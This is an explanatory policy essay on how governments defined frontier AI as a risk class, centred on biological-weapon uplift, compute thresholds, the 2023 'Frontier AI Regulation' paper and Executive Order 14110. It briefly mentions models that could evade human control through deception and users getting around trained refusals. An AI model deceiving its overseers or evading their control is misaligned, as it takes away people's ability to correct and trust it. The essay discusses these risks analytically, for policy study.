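# Frontier AI as a regulatory category: biological-weapon uplift and the definition of a risk class

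## General-purpose models, biological weapons and uplift

Governments and companies use "frontier AI" to mean the most capable general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Since 2023 governments have treated these models as a separate risk class, and one of the first reasons they gave was that the models might help people make biological weapons. Lawmakers define the class using different tests, so a model can fall inside it under one law and outside it under another. Judging those tests requires knowing roughly how developers build the models, why biological weapons have been so hard to make, and what researchers mean when they say that a model "helps".

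A general-purpose model is an AI model that developers train on broad data and that can do many different tasks, whereas older programs mostly did one. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe how these models are made in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Developers first collect an immense number of examples from across the internet. In pre-training, the largest round of training, the model processes these examples while an algorithm adjusts its parameters to reduce its errors. Parameters are the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside the model. Post-training then refines the model, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer. Finally, the developer builds the model into a product. OpenAI's ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and other software. Stanford researchers also named general-purpose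 models "foundation models" in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), because other developers build on them and inherit their defects.

One model can serve a student, a chemist and an attacker because nothing in pre-training ties the patterns it learns to a purpose. The same patterns let it explain to a student how viruses copy themselves and help a chemist work out why an experiment failed. An attacker's question may differ from the chemist's only in what the attacker plans to do with the answer. Biologists call such knowledge dual-use. In a podcast from the research institute RAND (2026), the biologist Steph Guerra explained that the same reasoning about biological systems can support research, diagnostics and teaching or, if misused, harmful designs. Developers can train a model to refuse some requests and add filters, but a filter works on the words of a request,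 not the intention behind them. A developer that publishes the parameters for anyone to download loses even that control and can no longer withdraw the model or see how people use it, as Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*.

As a rule of thumb, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that only transcribes speech can exceed that number and still fall outside the category because it does one narrow job. Definitions differ on specialised biological models, which learn mainly from data such as DNA or protein sequences and predict or design molecules instead of conversing. Bengio and colleagues count the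 more adaptable of them as general-purpose because scientists can use them for many tasks. Under the Commission's rule of thumb, most would fall outside the category because they do not generate language.

### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP: one addition or multiplication of the kind that AI chips perform. Engineers estimate the total for a language model with a short formula:

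training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two of these, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how the parameter should change in response to the error takes about four more.

Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data:

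6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

A model with 400 billion parameters and the same data needs proportionally more:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The two results lie on either side of 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. The formula matches one of the Commission's own examples, reported in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, in which a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens takes 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. The formula gives only an estimate and leaves out most of post-training. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, only the active parameters count.

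Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for AI training, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at its rated speed. Training the 70-billion-parameter model would therefore occupy about 33,000 of these chips for a week, and in practice for longer, because chips seldom reach their rated speed.

This number appeals to regulators because it is available early. A developer sets the model's size and the amount of data before training begins, so it can estimate compute in advance and can know the total before the finished model is tested. Capability can be tested only after training. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research service, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) count this early availability among the advantages of compute as a measure. They also warn that the link between pre-training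 compute and capability has weakened, partly because developers now get better answers by letting a model compute for longer when it is used.

### Why biological weapons have been hard to make

A biological weapon uses a living organism or a toxin to cause disease or death. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, prohibits its 189 member states from developing, producing, acquiring or stockpiling such weapons. Its drafters defined the ban by purpose rather than by a list of organisms so that it would cover undiscovered agents and still allow medical research. This also makes misuse hard to detect from outside, because a vaccine laboratory and a weapons laboratory can have much the same equipment.

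Attacks have been very rare. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* attributes this to the fact that people with the motive seldom also have the biological expertise and the resources. In general terms, a would-be producer needs five things:

- knowledge of the biology and of the methods;
- hands-on skill, much of it tacit, meaning that people acquire it by practice and rarely manage to write it down;
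- materials, some of them under legal control;
- equipment and a place to use it;
- an organisation that can hold a long and secret project together.

A text model helps with some of these much more than others. It can help most with knowledge, by gathering scattered published material and explaining it at the reader's level. How much it helps with hands-on skill is disputed. Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, argues that language models help with research and planning, but that most of the later work depends on laboratory practice and on intuition that takes years to form. Bengio and colleagues, however, say that some models can supply part of this tacit knowledge and comment on a user's photographs or video as the work goes on. A text model cannot supply materials or equipment, though it might advise on getting them. Guerra treats help with evading the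 controls on materials as a danger separate from uplift. A model can also draw up a schedule, but it cannot make a group of people competent or discreet. These limits may loosen, since AI agents (models that carry out tasks through other software) can now operate some biological design tools and laboratory equipment.

The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had large funds and scientifically trained members, but its several attempts to produce and release biological agents in the early 1990s caused no known deaths. It did kill people with sarin, a chemical nerve agent, most notoriously on the Tokyo subway in 1995. In TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears*, Seth Donoughe of the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio names lack of the right expertise as a major reason why past attempts at biological weapons failed. That is plausible for Aum too, but expertise includes both knowledge a chatbot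 can explain and skills people learn only through practice, so the sect's failure does not settle how much a chatbot would have helped.

### Uplift and marginal risk

Uplift is how much better a person does at a task with an AI model than with the other resources available, such as internet search. Because uplift is a comparison, a model's answers alone cannot establish it. An uplift study gives two groups the same task, one with the model and the other with only those other resources, and compares their results. Researchers generally use harmless procedures that require similar skills, because setting the task that worries them could break national security law or the Biological Weapons Convention.

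A model can score high on biology questions and still provide little uplift, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model correctly answers 80% of the questions on a hard biology test, while specialists answer 40%. Suppose also that a project succeeds only if the person gets all four requirements right, with the chances below. The chance that the whole project succeeds is the product of those four chances.

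| Person and help | Knowledge | Hands-on skill | Materials and equipment | Organisation | Whole project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice, internet only | 50% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Novice, model adds knowledge | 90% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 0.9% |
| Novice, model adds knowledge and skill | 90% | 30% | 20% | 50% | 2.7% |
| Trained scientist, internet only | 95% | 80% | 50% | 60% | 22.8% |
| Trained scientist, model adds knowledge | 97% | 80% | 50% | 60% | 23.3% |

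In the second row, the model gives the novice nearly all the missing knowledge, but the project still fails more than 99 times in 100. The third row changes only one assumption, that the model can also pass on some practical skill, and the novice's chance of success triples. Much of the dispute over biological uplift is about which of these two rows is closer to the truth.

The arithmetic is simplified. It treats the requirements as independent, though a person who is good at one is often good at another, and it allows only one attempt, though a patient group could make many. Still, the basic effect is real. In Olvera's example, seven steps that each have an even chance of success will all succeed less than once in a hundred tries. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) found a result similar to the table's second row in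 a laboratory, where novices with models that do well on biology tests completed the core work no more often than novices with the internet alone. On tasks that need only a computer, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that models often raised novices to expert level. The two findings are compatible, since a computer task tests mainly the first column of the table. Missing skill does not fully explain the laboratory result, because the models also frequently gave wrong advice, according to an analysis of the participants' transcripts by SecureBio and RAND that Homeland Security News Wire reported in *Our Picks*.

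The last two rows of the table are for the scientist. In relative terms, the model almost doubles the novice's chance but raises the scientist's by only about a fiftieth. In percentage points, the two gains are nearly equal, at 0.4 and 0.5. Which measure matters depends on how many people of each kind would try. Novices are far more numerous, so uplift to them would widen the pool of people who could do harm. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift in this direction, with capabilities that once belonged to state programmes becoming available to new actors.

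A separate concern is that trained scientists who can already do dangerous work could use AI to do it faster or to design something that does not occur in nature. A government with its own laboratories and specialists has little to learn from a chatbot, but might gain more from specialised biological models. Public evidence on states is thin because data on how they use AI is often classified. The distinction between beginners and experts matters for regulation because a test of whether a model helps beginners provides little evidence of how much it would help an expert team.

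Marginal risk is the risk to society that a model adds beyond what existing tools and information already allow. It depends on uplift, which is how much the model helps people perform a task, and also on how many people would misuse the model and how well defences such as controls on materials hold. Kapoor and colleagues developed the idea for open models, comparing the risk of these models with that of closed models and older technology such as web search. In 2024 they reviewed the research and found it insufficient to establish the marginal risk of open models in several areas, including biological weapons.

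A model's measured uplift can depend heavily on the baseline. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a novice's chance of success is 0.5% with the internet and 0.9% with a new model, but that an older model, free to download, already raises it to 0.8%. The new model adds 0.4 percentage points compared with the internet, but only 0.1 compared with the older model. Both figures are correct, and the second is the better guide to what a ban on the new model alone would achieve. But a regulator who looked only at such comparisons could approve a long series of small increases without noticing how large the total had become.

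### Four ways of drawing the line

A regulator cannot measure uplift before a model exists, and measuring it afterwards is slow (the laboratory work in the trial by Hong and colleagues took eight weeks). Legislators and officials have therefore based their rules on things that are easier to establish. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes training compute as a less direct indicator of risk than capability, and treats the two as tools with different functions, not as substitutes. The cases since 2023 define what is covered in four ways, sometimes in combination. A compute threshold covers a model once its training compute passes a stated number. A capability threshold covers a model once tests show, or cannot rule out, that it can do a stated dangerous thing. A developer-based test covers a company based on its revenue or spending, alone or together with a compute threshold. Under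 a national-security designation, security officials decide whether the rules cover a particular model, using criteria they may keep classified.

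## The 2023 paper that defined frontier AI

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made "frontier AI" a regulatory term. The white paper, published on 6 July 2023 and revised that November, argued that governments should write special rules for general-purpose models that could endanger public safety on a large scale. It defined the category by the capabilities a model might have, whether or not a tester had found them. Toby Shevlane and colleagues had already used the phrase earlier that year, in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, for models that were near or beyond the level of the most capable existing ones and differed from other models in scale, design or behaviour.

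The paper has 24 authors. Eight listed affiliations with AI companies or their research arms: four with OpenAI, two with Google DeepMind, one with Microsoft and one with Cohere For AI. A ninth worked on it as a contractor for OpenAI. Most of the others came from universities and policy institutes such as the Centre for the Governance of AI, and two from a law firm. Anderljung and colleagues warn that authorship does not imply agreement with every claim in the paper, and they disagreed on the definition itself.

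### Possible danger as the test

*Frontier AI Regulation* defines frontier AI as "highly capable foundation models that could exhibit dangerous capabilities", meaning capabilities that would pose severe risks to public safety. Those risks are serious physical harm or the worldwide disruption of something society depends on, whether through misuse or by accident. The paper's first example is a model that lets a non-expert design and make new biological or chemical weapons. The others are mass-produced disinformation tailored to each reader, cyberattacks of unprecedented power, and models that evade human control by deception. The paper says the weapons capability was "starting to emerge", but the two studies it describes in support concern drugs and toxic chemicals, not pathogens. One used a narrow drug-discovery program, which the paper's definition would exclude.

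The definition covers models that "could" have dangerous capabilities because Anderljung and colleagues wanted developers to assess a model's risks before and during training, when nobody yet knows what the finished model will be able to do. Rules limited to models with proven dangerous capabilities would come too late for that. In their view, no model in use in 2023 appeared to pose severe risks, so the class had no confirmed members when they defined it. They advised regulators to assume that the next generation might qualify.

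This makes the definition hard to apply. Someone has to judge how likely an unbuilt model is to be dangerous, and Anderljung and colleagues admit that there is no rigorous way to do this. Once the model is built, it belongs in the class if testers find a dangerous capability, but it may still belong there if they find none, because a user might later bring one out with better prompts or additional software.

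Some of the 24 preferred to define frontier AI as development aimed at new and broad capabilities, which a regulator could recognise by, for example, a training run larger than that of any model already in use. Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and Timothy Fist, one of the 24, reached a similar view after running workshops in the summer of 2023. They observed that "frontier" ordinarily means the leading edge, which moves. A 2023 model that could help a novice make a weapon would still count as frontier AI ten years later under the risk-based definition, but would drop out under the moving definition while remaining just as dangerous. The moving definition would also include a record-breaking model that proved harmless. Toner and Fist still thought it more workable, at least for rules intended to show governments where the technology was heading.

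Narrow models fall outside the paper's definition even if they are dangerous. Anderljung and colleagues reason that anyone who builds a model to maximise a compound's toxicity intends the harm or can foresee it, so a more targeted law would fit better. That is persuasive for a model built to do damage, but less so for specialised biological models, whose developers usually have medicine in mind. More advanced forms of tools such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, could pose serious risks, and Toner and Fist leave open how regulators should handle such tools.

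### Why rules on use would not be enough

Many existing and proposed AI rules at the time covered particular settings, such as policing or critical infrastructure. Anderljung and colleagues thought these rules were useful but insufficient, partly because capabilities can appear unexpectedly. A model's average error falls smoothly as developers add compute and data, but its skill at a particular task can jump. As language models grew, they abruptly became able to unscramble words and answer questions in Farsi. Some researchers call these jumps a mirage created by all-or-nothing scoring, because the improvement often looks gradual when nearly correct answers get partial credit. Anderljung and colleagues reply that the all-or-nothing result is often the one that matters, and that nobody knows beforehand which partial score would predict it. Capabilities can also grow after release, when users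 train a model further on specialist data or connect it to other software.

Misuse of released models is also hard to prevent, because some users get around the refusals that developers train into the models. Nearly every measure against misuse also hinders good uses.

Finally, models spread. Building one of the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running one costs far less, so many more people could misuse such a model than could build it. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to the parameters of its LLaMA model, and within a week users had posted them on public websites. Competitors also catch up. About seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, DeepMind had developed a model that outperformed it. Anderljung and colleagues caution that their examples may not be typical.

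Anderljung and colleagues concluded that regulation had to begin during development and proposed three building blocks. Experts from industry, universities and civil society would write safety standards. Developers would register and report to a regulator, which could also audit them and protect whistleblowers. To enforce the standards, governments could start with voluntary certification, then give an authority the power to impose fines. The strictest option was to require a licence to release a frontier model, or even to develop one. One precedent they cited for controlling development was the US Federal Select Agent Program, which requires most people who hold certain dangerous organisms or toxins to register with the government, pass security checks and accept inspections, even if they only do research. They thought licensing could be excessive for the models of 2023 and reserved it for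 activities with evidence of potential large-scale harm.

The standards would require developers to assess each model's risks, bring in outside experts, decide how to release the model based on the assessed risk, and monitor it after release. The examples for all four grades of risk come from biology.

| Result of the assessment | Example | What the developer would do |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | A chatbot that answers school-level biology questions | Release it without extra restrictions |
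| No severe risk found, but much uncertainty | An assistant that reads and combines scientific papers as well as a person but produces no new insights | Keep the parameters from high-risk parties and monitor use for a period such as 12 months |
| Severe risk from some uses | An assistant that helps develop vaccines but, without strong safeguards, could also help with dangerous pathogens | Check who the users are, prohibit some uses and monitor closely |
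| Severe risk that safeguards cannot reliably contain | An assistant that could create a pandemic threat largely by itself | Withhold it, guard it against theft and consider deleting it |

Anderljung and colleagues add that a capability should count as dangerous only if its marginal risk is significant.

### Turning the definition into law

Anderljung and colleagues concede that their definition is too imprecise for binding rules, and they look for a better one in an appendix. They say a legal definition should cover only models that there is good reason to believe are dangerous, and should let developers tell before training whether the rules will apply. These requirements conflict because the evidence of danger comes mostly from the finished model.

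One option is for an expert regulator to keep a list of dangerous capabilities. The regulator could revise the list as knowledge improved, but might also keep adding to it until it burdened harmless work. The list also would not identify which training runs could produce those capabilities.

The simplest option is a compute threshold, and the paper suggests 10²⁶ FLOP as an example. That is nearly three times the total for the 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier calculation. The paper estimates that the computing for a training run of that size would cost around $100 million or more, so a developer large enough to exceed the threshold could probably afford to comply. It also proposes a blanket exemption below such a threshold, to spare small companies and universities.

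A fixed number goes out of date as algorithms improve. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D.* (2023), the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic told US senators that algorithmic efficiency was roughly doubling every year. At that rate, a capability that took 10²⁶ FLOP in 2023 would need, three years later,

10²⁶ ÷ 2³ = 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP

A developer could then reach the same performance with an eighth of the threshold compute. Anderljung and colleagues suggest using a formula to lower the threshold as newer models do better on standard tests, much as governments adjust sums of money in law for inflation. Toner and Fist add that a threshold that triggers heavy obligations would tempt developers to count their compute in ways that keep them below it. They compare this with people who split large bank transactions to stay below the $10,000 at which American banks must report them.

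Regulators could instead cover only models that are more capable than those already shown to be safe. The covered class would shrink as evidence of safety accumulated. But a new model may be smaller than a safe one and still surpass it in some dangerous respect because of a better algorithm or different data, and a regulator would need sensitive information to find this out. Anderljung and colleagues found none of the options fully satisfactory and expected any definition to include some harmless models.

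### From the paper to the White House

Within three weeks the word "frontier" had appeared in a government document and in the name of a trade body. On 21 July 2023 seven companies made voluntary commitments at the White House, whose *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more followed in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

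The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), which contains the text of the commitments, applies the model-specific promises only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". It gives GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of that frontier, so the promises covered their successors but not those two models. For each major release in scope, the companies promised red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm. The list of subjects for these tests begins with biological, chemical and radiological risks, including the ways a model might "lower barriers to entry" for weapons. The companies also promised to report publicly on capabilities and safety tests and to join a body that would develop standards for frontier AI safety. The commitments set no level of danger at which a company had to withhold a model and carried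 no penalties.

Five days later Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced such a body, the Frontier Model Forum. OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum* (2023) lists its aims as safety research, best practices and sharing information with policymakers. The announcement reproduced in *Microsoft, Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI launch Frontier Model Forum* defines frontier models as large-scale models that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing models and can perform many kinds of task. Futurum Group remarked in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, and Anthropic Form AI Industry Group* that the term was not yet widely accepted.

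The paper's definition of "frontier" referred to danger, but the Forum's did not. The White House and the Forum both used the moving definition, which is easier to apply but has no direct connection to weapons. It is unclear how much the paper itself spread the term. The commitments do not cite it, and people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft had helped write it, so the paper and the commitments may both reflect a vocabulary that the companies already shared.

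### What lawmakers heard about biology

Amodei testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 25 July. The other witnesses were the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). Amodei said that Anthropic and biosecurity experts had spent six months studying whether language models could contribute to the misuse of biology. He said that some steps towards a biological weapon require knowledge that people cannot find on Google or in textbooks, and that current models could fill in some of these steps, but "incompletely and unreliably". He warned of a substantial risk that models would supply all the missing pieces within two to three years if progress continued in a straight line and developers did not add safeguards.

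Senators could not check Amodei's forecast from his written testimony, which describes the study only "at a very coarse level of detail" and gives no number of testers, scores or comparison group. He did offer private briefings. Secrecy is understandable for such a subject, but it left the public with a company's account of its own model. The forecast also assumes that a trend in what models know will carry over to what people can do with them. Its two-to-three-year period ended between mid-2025 and mid-2026. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, which used models from mid-2025, is evidence against the claim that this knowledge would produce many more capable attackers, though it does not refute the prediction about what models would know.

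A few weeks earlier, a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had provided weaker public evidence. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes three groups of three to four students without scientific training. Each group had one hour and one shared computer to ask GPT-4 and other chatbots how a non-expert might cause a pandemic. The groups reported that the chatbots had named possible pathogens, pointed to published methods and suggested ways past some practical obstacles. Nobody did any laboratory work. Soice and colleagues concluded that chatbots could make pandemic agents widely accessible once scientists had credibly identified them, but said the chatbots of 2023 could not yet reliably guide a non-expert through the whole process.

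The exercise had no control group, and students could also use search engines on their own devices, so the results do not separate the chatbots' help from what the internet already offered. The students were also not typical novices, since experts had already lectured to them on biological risk. Soice and colleagues call it a qualitative exercise without replicated prompts or detailed records. It showed that chatbots would discuss the subject with beginners and say something relevant, which was worth knowing in 2023. But it could not measure uplift, and controlled trials came later.

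Soice and colleagues recommended that outside specialists test every new language model larger than GPT-3 before the public got access. OpenAI had announced GPT-3 in 2020, so this threshold would have covered models well behind the most advanced ones. Someone worried mainly about pandemics would care little whether the model that helped an attacker was the newest.

### Why biology came first

Supporters of regulation had several reasons for putting biology ahead of other dangers. The argument about the knowledge barrier appears most clearly in official documents. A text model provides knowledge, so if a lack of knowledge stops most would-be attackers, the model removes what protects the public. The commitments' phrase about lowering barriers to entry expresses this argument almost exactly.

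The other main argument was scale of harm. Soice and colleagues compared Covid-19, which they say killed at least 20 million people, with a large nuclear explosion in a city, which would kill considerably fewer. The commitments refer to significant national security risks, so severity clearly mattered to officials. But scale alone does not explain the list, because it puts chemical and radiological weapons, which cannot spread from person to person, on the same line as biological ones.

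The pandemic probably made the danger easier to imagine, and Anderljung and colleagues used Covid-19 as their measure of a catastrophe, but the commitments do not mention it. There is similarly little evidence for the explanation that biology already had a taboo and institutions. The Biological Weapons Convention had banned such weapons for decades, and agencies already supervised dangerous organisms, so governments could extend old rules instead of inventing new ones. That is a good practical reason, but the commitments mention neither the treaty nor those agencies. Toner and Fist name cybersecurity and nuclear technology as examples of fields in which the government has special expertise for testing models.

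The treaty also includes rivals such as the United States, China and Russia, which would make biological weapons a promising subject for international agreement. This seems to have mattered little in July 2023, when the White House spoke only of working with "allies and partners". It became more relevant at the Bletchley Park summit that November.

Advocacy by companies and biosecurity groups is easier to trace. Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, had raised similar concerns in Senate testimony in March, according to Amodei. Two of the MIT paper's five authors had affiliations with SecureBio. Amodei says that Anthropic had recently briefed a number of US officials and researchers at private institutes, "all of whom found our results disquieting". After the hearing, TRT World's *US senators alarmed over bioweapons risk by AI* (2023) reported alarm among both Democrats and Republicans. The warnings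 therefore reached officials and worried some of them, though the account of the briefings comes from Anthropic itself. The companies had made their commitments four days before the hearing, so the hearing cannot explain them, but the briefings and Matheny's testimony could have contributed.

### The charge of industry capture

Because the companies helped to write the paper, made the commitments and founded the Forum, critics suspected that they were shaping the rules in their own favour. Gina Helfrich, in *The harms of terminology* (2024), argued that people should reject the term "frontier AI". On this view, the term presents the largest developers as pioneers whom governments must consult, and makes their products seem more powerful than they are. Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*, wrote that the Forum might be "the first true A.I. lobby".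 Senators also had doubts, and one, quoted in the Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing*, spoke of "massive companies that threaten to become a total law unto themselves".

Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge that regulators with too little expertise would depend on the companies they supervise, and that licensing could concentrate power in the few firms that hold licences. They recommend that governments hire their own specialists, consult a wide range of groups, make officials wait before taking jobs in the industry, and help smaller developers with the cost of compliance. A high compute threshold would also place the burden on the largest companies first. Amodei told senators that strict testing might slow AI development substantially and that this might be necessary. A company seeking only an advantage would be unlikely to ask for that. But rules can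 cost an established company money and still protect it, if newcomers find them harder to meet. The proposed remedies also depend on governments carrying them out, and in 2023 most of the people able to test these models worked for the companies that built them.

Another objection is that talk of future weapons distracts from harms that people already suffer. Toner and Fist agree that discrimination, disinformation and job losses do not come mainly from the most advanced models, so rules on frontier AI would largely miss them. Anderljung and colleagues answer that their rules would complement other laws and that present risks also need urgent action. The July commitments partly support this answer, since the companies also promised research on bias and privacy, and ways of marking AI-generated images and sound. But these promises were vaguer than the ones on testing. Legislators also have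 limited time, so one subject can crowd out another even when nobody intends it.

The objection about the burden on open models is harder to answer. Anderljung and colleagues call open release an important public good that lowers costs and lets outside researchers examine models. But they want developers to withhold the parameters of potentially dangerous models until they can show that release is safe, as security researchers keep a software flaw secret until the manufacturer has repaired it. A manufacturer can usually repair a flaw within months, whereas nobody knows how to make a downloadable model permanently refuse harmful requests, so the wait might never end. Kapoor and colleagues found that research had not established the marginal risk of open models, so the case for waiting rested on precaution.

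The restrictions could also apply to some models below the threshold. Someone could download an open model trained with slightly less than 10²⁶ FLOP and train it further until the total passed the threshold. To close this gap, Anderljung and colleagues suggest minimal requirements for the open release of models one or two orders of magnitude below the threshold (10²⁵ or even 10²⁴ FLOP). At the lower figure, the requirements would cover the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, which used 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a sixteenth of the frontier threshold.

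## Executive Order 14110 and its two compute thresholds

On 30 October 2023, three months after the first companies made their voluntary commitments, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110. It required companies to tell the government about the training, security and safety testing of their most capable models. The order described those models by the dangers they might pose, much as Anderljung and colleagues had done, but used training compute to decide who had to report. The general threshold was 10²⁶ FLOP, but for models trained mainly on biological sequence data it was 10²³ FLOP, a thousand times lower.

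### The definition of a dual-use foundation model

The Federal Register published the order's full text as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Section 3(k) defines the covered models, which it calls "dual-use foundation models," by five elements.

| Element | Meaning | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on broad data | The training data cover many subjects | A model trained only on chemical compounds, for example |
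| Generally uses self-supervision | The model learns by predicting missing parts of its data, so nobody has to label each example | Very little, since "generally" allows exceptions |
| At least tens of billions of parameters | The model is large | A small model, however dangerous |
| Applicable across a wide range of contexts | People can use it for many kinds of work | A program with one job |
| High performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety | The model can do something dangerous, or someone could easily modify it so that it can | A large model that is harmless and would be hard to make harmful |

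The definition gives three examples of dangerous performance. The first is "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to design, synthesise, acquire or use CBRN weapons. This example describes uplift to beginners, so a model that helped only trained scientists would not match it, but could still meet the definition because the list is not exhaustive. The second is enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws in many kinds of target. The third is permitting the evasion of human control through deception or obfuscation, which could happen without an attacker. Anderljung and colleagues had named close equivalents of all three in their paper. Their other example, mass-produced disinformation, does not appear in the definition.

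A model capable of helping a novice make a weapon met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards, such as training it to refuse. The drafters therefore classified the model itself rather than the product that customers see.

Like the definition in the 2023 paper, the order's definition is hard to apply before a model exists. It does not specify what level of performance counts as "high" or how much work an "easy" modification may take. A company planning a training run could not have worked out from section 3(k) alone whether it had to report.

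### Two numbers in place of the definition

Biden told the Secretary of Commerce to set technical conditions for reporting and to update them regularly. Until the Secretary set them, companies had to report on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training used primarily biological sequence data. The order counts both integer and floating-point operations, so a developer could not stay below a threshold by switching from one to the other.

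A separate interim rule covered computing clusters, meaning groups of connected machines in one data centre, with a theoretical maximum of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. That speed helps to show how far apart the two model thresholds are. A cluster running at exactly that rate would need:

10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 1,000,000 seconds, or about 11.6 days

10²³ ÷ 10²⁰ = 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes

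At the rated speed of the A100 chip from the earlier example, roughly 530 chips would reach the lower threshold of 10²³ operations in a week, and roughly 530,000 would reach the higher threshold of 10²⁶ in the same time. A well-funded university group could afford to pass the lower threshold, but only a handful of companies could pass the higher one.

The order does not explain either number. The higher one is the figure Anderljung and colleagues had used as an example. The drafters presumably chose a lower number for biology because biological models are much smaller and none would have reached 10²⁶.

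The 10²³ threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data does not match the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model. A model trained only on DNA has not learned from broad data in the ordinary sense, does not work across a wide range of contexts and may have fewer than ten billion parameters. It could fail three parts of the definition and still exceed the threshold, and Section 4.2(b) applies the reporting rules to "any model" that does. Read literally, the interim rule covered a kind of model that the definition excludes and the order does not define separately.

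### Reporting under a defence-supply law

Passing a threshold created a duty to report. It did not create a duty to obtain permission, and no official could stop a release because of what a report contained. Companies had to tell the government about:

- their current and planned training of such models, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the parameters, and how they guarded them;
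- the results of red-team tests, and what they had done in response.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurement standards, was to write guidance on the tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any testing they had conducted on four subjects, the first being whether a model made it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons. This interim list omitted chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, although the definition includes them. The wording left a gap because a company that had run no biological tests had no results to report.

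Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry towards national defence. It also allows the government to demand information for studies of whether American industry can meet defence needs. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency in charge of the reports, explained how AI models fitted this law when it proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024). The bureau said that makers of military equipment, intelligence devices and cybersecurity software already used AI, so the government needed to know whether the best models would be available, reliable and secure. It added that the government had to prepare for adversaries or non-state actors who might use the models to develop weapons.

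The order thus justified biological testing under a law about military supply, on the ground that the defence industry should be ready for biological threats. That is a reasonable basis for asking companies questions but a much weaker one for telling a company to withhold a chatbot from the public, which may be one reason the order required only reports.

On 26 January 2024, within the 90 days that Biden had allowed, the Bureau sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified. Its proposed rule followed on 11 September. Every quarter, companies would notify the Bureau of any training run above 10²⁶ operations under way or planned for the next six months, and would then have 30 days to answer its questions. The Bureau specified that one multiplication combined with one addition counts as two operations; counting it as one would have halved a developer's total. It estimated that between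 zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, and that reporting would take them about 5,000 hours a year in total. It also acknowledged that the 10²⁶ threshold was above "all or virtually all" models then in use.

The Bureau left the biological threshold out of the rule and said it would cover models above that threshold in a separate survey. The rule was still a proposal in November 2024, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. By then, the general threshold had led to one round of mandatory reporting, and the law kept the answers confidential. State legislators later reused the 10²⁶ threshold, but the 10²³ threshold for biology had not been included in a draft regulation.

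### Models that write DNA and proteins

The lower threshold was still an early attempt to deal with a real difference between specialised biological models and language models. Biological models work with sequences, the strings of letters that represent DNA or proteins, instead of ordinary text. The Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) distinguishes language models, which give technical guidance, from biological design tools, which can design new proteins and predict how a genetic change will affect an organism.

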